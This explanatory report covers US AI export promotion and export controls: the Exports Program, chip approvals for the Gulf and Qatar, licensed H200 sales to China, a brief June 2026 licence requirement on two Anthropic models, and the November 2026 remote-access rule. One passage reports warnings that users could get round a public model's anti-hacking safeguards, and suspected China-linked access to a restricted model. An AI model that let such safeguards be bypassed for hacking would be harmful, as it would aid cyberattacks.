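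Projects that do need government help may lack customers. Microsoft and G42's data centre in Kenya, announced before the order, has stalled despite significant support from the American and Kenyan governments. IFP concludes that companies should start small, for example with cloud services from a nearby country, and expand as demand grows. It wants Commerce to look for evidence of lasting demand in every proposal. Commerce made such evidence, in the form of letters from interested buyers, optional for pre-set consortia.

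### What the on-demand phase changes

An on-demand application seeks support for a specific foreign deal and needs to cover only the layers the deal requires. This removes much of the burden on specialised companies. It also reduces the risk of weak demand, because the companies must start from an identified opportunity. However, a buyer's interest does not prove that a data centre will have enough users.

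The criteria remain vague in the new phase. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), which introduced the two routes, described a single selection process for both. Additionality could become a bigger problem, since a deal with a known buyer is more likely to go ahead without help.

Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department ask each company what is blocking its deal and how federal support would remove it. In most cases, companies would find the buyers. In a few important cases, Commerce and the Trade and Development Agency would write up a foreign buyer's needs, collect proposals from American companies and let the buyer choose. Competition between American suppliers would reassure buyers who worry about depending on a single company.

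### Measuring success

IFP wants the government to judge the programme by working projects, not by the sums that companies announce at signing ceremonies. Its measures include the time from the start of construction to the first customers, the share of promised capacity that companies build, how much of that capacity customers use, and whether the project makes a profit without further federal support. An operator can fill a data centre by cutting prices, so IFP would also track operating earnings per megawatt.

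Other measures, which concern strategy, are how long customers' contracts last, how many customers renew, and whether foreign organisations adopt American or international security standards. The April call did not require consortia to report any of these.

IFP also proposes a simple way to estimate how much computing power the programme can take credit for:

credited computing power = project's computing power × (federal financing ÷ total financing)

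If federal lenders provided $50 million towards a $500 million data centre, the programme would get credit for 10 per cent of the data centre's computing power. IFP would then compare the credited amount with what the government spent. The formula would stop officials from claiming credit for a whole $10 billion data centre after contributing one dollar.

But the government's share of the financing is a poor guide to additionality. A small insurance policy could persuade hesitant investors to fund a whole project, while a large loan could go to a company that would have built the data centre anyway. The measure would also give no credit for diplomatic help. IFP recognises that officials need a fuller method and points to development lenders, which also assess whether their support made a project happen sooner, improved it technically or drew in other investors.

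## How export promotion fits with export controls

Within the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration promotes designated packages, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether suppliers may ship the chips. BIS can refuse a licence even for a package that gets priority review.

BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps in May 2025 and issued a replacement eighteen months later. In the meantime, the administration made deals for individual countries, opened a route for chip sales to China and briefly blocked foreign access to two American AI models.

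### Chips for the Gulf

In November 2025 Commerce approved chip sales to two state-backed AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, and BIS was to monitor them. In the statement, Commerce linked the approvals to the Action Plan and promised further exports of the American AI stack.

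A deal with Qatar followed a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) limits the deal to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The terms cover physical security, remote access and checks on who the customers are.

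American companies would therefore run up to two-thirds of Qatar's allowance. IFP considers this safer than selling hardware outright, because an American operator can check its customers, keep records of how they use the chips and cut off their access. A company that sells the chips can't track them once they leave the country.

Deals like these are slow to make. IFP says US officials spent a year negotiating with the Emirates before Trump's visit in May 2025, and doubts that they could do the same with dozens of countries. Poorer countries also have less to offer than Qatar, whose chip agreement followed an economic partnership that the Commerce Department values at $1.2 trillion or more, including investment in the United States.

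### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously presumed it would deny license applications for such sales. In January it announced a rule, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), under which it would judge each application individually.

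The law firm Pillsbury (2026) sets out the conditions. A chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000, about a third more than an H100, and its memory speed must also fall below a set limit. The exporter must show that:

- sales to China will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for the US market
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States
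- an independent American laboratory has tested samples
- the buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use
- nobody will use the chips for military purposes or weapons

Under US policy, if Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China. The policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the US on their way to China. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US.

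Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found that deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's US licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

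Sales then grew, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. In mid-November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) notes that Nvidia also left these sales out of its forecast.

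The argument for selling to China resembles the argument for the Exports Program. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Another argument is that companies invest less in research when their market shrinks. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) makes this argument and cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that chip controls had cut American companies' market value by more than $150 billion.

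Opponents of H200 sales to China want to keep computing power from Chinese AI developers. The sales could also hurt the Exports Program directly because, as CNAS warned, every H200 in China can free a Chinese chip for export. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, favours exporting advanced computing, "just not to China". Bloomfield and Gordon would tighten controls and compensate the affected companies with tax credits, so that they would have less reason to lobby for exceptions.

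Beijing's behaviour weakens the case for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing wanted to steer demand towards domestic chips, so it discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying H200s. If China buys American chips only until it can replace them, the sales bring Nvidia revenue but give the United States little lasting influence.

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress 30 days' notice before BIS licenses exports of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. By early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

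### The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 BIS told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos can find security flaws in software, so Anthropic had limited it to selected companies. Fable is the public version, with safeguards against use in hacking. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals in the United States, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

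Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

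The government had two security concerns. First, it had been warned that users could get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem because it did not consider the risk serious. Second, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the government suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. China might then have used Mythos for cyberattacks or trained its own models on Mythos's answers. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the safeguards.

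A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Kessler later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said BIS had not sent the decision to other departments for the review that licence applications normally receive, because a letter to a single company did not require one.

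The timing was awkward for the Exports Program because the call for proposals was still open. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that a government willing to cut off foreign users so suddenly had stopped following the program's strategy. Fortune (2026) quotes him mocking a government that wanted to sell advanced chips to China but ban Britain from using the best American models. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it.

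Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy was less worried, telling Axios that the case might be a one-off and that the programme's benefits remained, though companies would need a backup in case a layer of their package became unavailable. Commerce received 78 applications by the deadline, which fell on the day it lifted the controls, so the dispute did not deter large numbers of American companies. The applications are weak evidence of how foreign buyers reacted, and those buyers would suffer from a cut-off.

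The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model and promoted it as free from border restrictions. Japan's Sakana also advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". This marketing shows that rivals saw an opening, but not how many customers they won. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, reports that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called the cut-off a "wake-up call". Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared, recalls that European distrust of American technology companies lasted for years, even after the government reformed its practices.

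Officials could now raise similar objections before customers depend on a model. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system in which developers can show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not take part, which makes the system less voluntary than it looks. The legal basis remains uncertain because, according to an analysis in Lawfare, it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export.

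### The November 2026 rule

BIS said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips without a licence could therefore rent them in another country. Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences, as the law blog CM Trade Law (2026) explains, but companies could still rent the chips. Bloomfield and Gordon say the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule helped Chinese AI companies to use billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips this way.

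The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows the gap. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across them.

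The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. A Chinese video app can therefore keep using American chips abroad to recommend videos, but it cannot freely rent a large cluster to train a chatbot.

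The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. The Commerce Department can add more countries. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

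Suppose an Indonesian telecoms company wants 2,000 Nvidia chips for its own data centre in Jakarta. The seller now needs a licence, but an American cloud company can import the same chips without one and rent them to the telecoms company. The telecoms company gets the computing power either way, but renting leaves an American company in control of the hardware. The exemption does not lift the restriction on remote access, so the American operator would still need a licence to serve a large Chinese customer.

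The main cases now look like this:

| Destination of the chips | Licence for advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Indonesian company in Indonesia | Required |
| American cloud company in Indonesia | Not required, but the exporter must report |
| American cloud company in Qatar | Required |
| Indian company in India | Generally not required |
| Chinese-owned company outside China | Required |
| Data centre anywhere that supplies Chinese companies above the threshold | Required, with an exemption for recommendation systems |

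The new rule is narrower than the one it replaced. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights, and most countries whose purchases the old rule would have capped can keep buying freely. But any consortium now needs a licence to sell hardware to local owners in Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand, three countries that IFP wants the Exports Program to attract. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, the same day that Commerce named the first 33 packages.

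Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Companies and governments can comment until 19 January 2027.

### Smuggling and security conditions

The rule appeared during a dispute over Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). House Democrats have asked for records on a related investigation in Singapore (*U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, EconoTimes, 2026).

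IFP proposed security conditions for the Exports Program almost a year before the rule. Under its proposal, packages that give a foreign country direct access to large numbers of advanced chips would have to include customer checks, cybersecurity and anti-smuggling measures. In riskier places, such as Malaysia and Indonesia, sellers might also have to verify the chips' location, which Nvidia can already do for its Blackwell chips. BIS could process applications faster for packages that met these standards, and small sales would face few restrictions.

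Location checks could help reveal a chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Data centres would still need to check their customers, because location checks would not reveal a Chinese company renting a chip that stayed in Kuala Lumpur.

Officials have to follow up on both kinds of check. S&P Global reports that BIS has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found that, as of July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The gap makes promises of constant monitoring in the Gulf harder to trust, though it does not prove that enforcement is weak.

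### Whether promotion and control conflict

Critics see a contradiction in asking other countries to rely on American AI while keeping the power to take it away. The government replies, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it promotes American technology for legitimate business and stops uses that threaten national security. IFP argues that good safeguards could allow more exports, including to countries already under controls.

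The Gulf approvals support IFP's argument. Commerce approved the export of large numbers of chips to a region where it had feared diversion, and made the approvals conditional on security requirements. The approvals are imperfect evidence because the Gulf states also offered investment and diplomatic ties, but they show that controls and large sales can coexist.

Safeguards make exports possible only when buyers know what the safeguards are and can meet them, so the argument is weaker for the June order. G42 could keep its chips by meeting its security conditions, but a British hospital that used Fable could do nothing to keep its access.

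Buyers in Brazil and Indonesia have more options than the hospital did, because they can apply for a licence or rent from an American company. But a government that wants sovereign AI may see the exemption as a way to push it towards American cloud providers. The exemption does have a security justification, because BIS can supervise American operators more easily than foreign ones. It also gives those operators an advantage over every local competitor, which makes it harder to persuade buyers that security is the only motive.

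IFP had warned that sudden changes in controls could delay projects and raise their costs, and had urged the administration to plan export promotion and controls together. If Commerce had set security conditions for Brazil and Indonesia when it opened the call in April 2026, consortia could have designed their packages to meet them. Instead, companies applied by June and learned of the new licence requirement in November.
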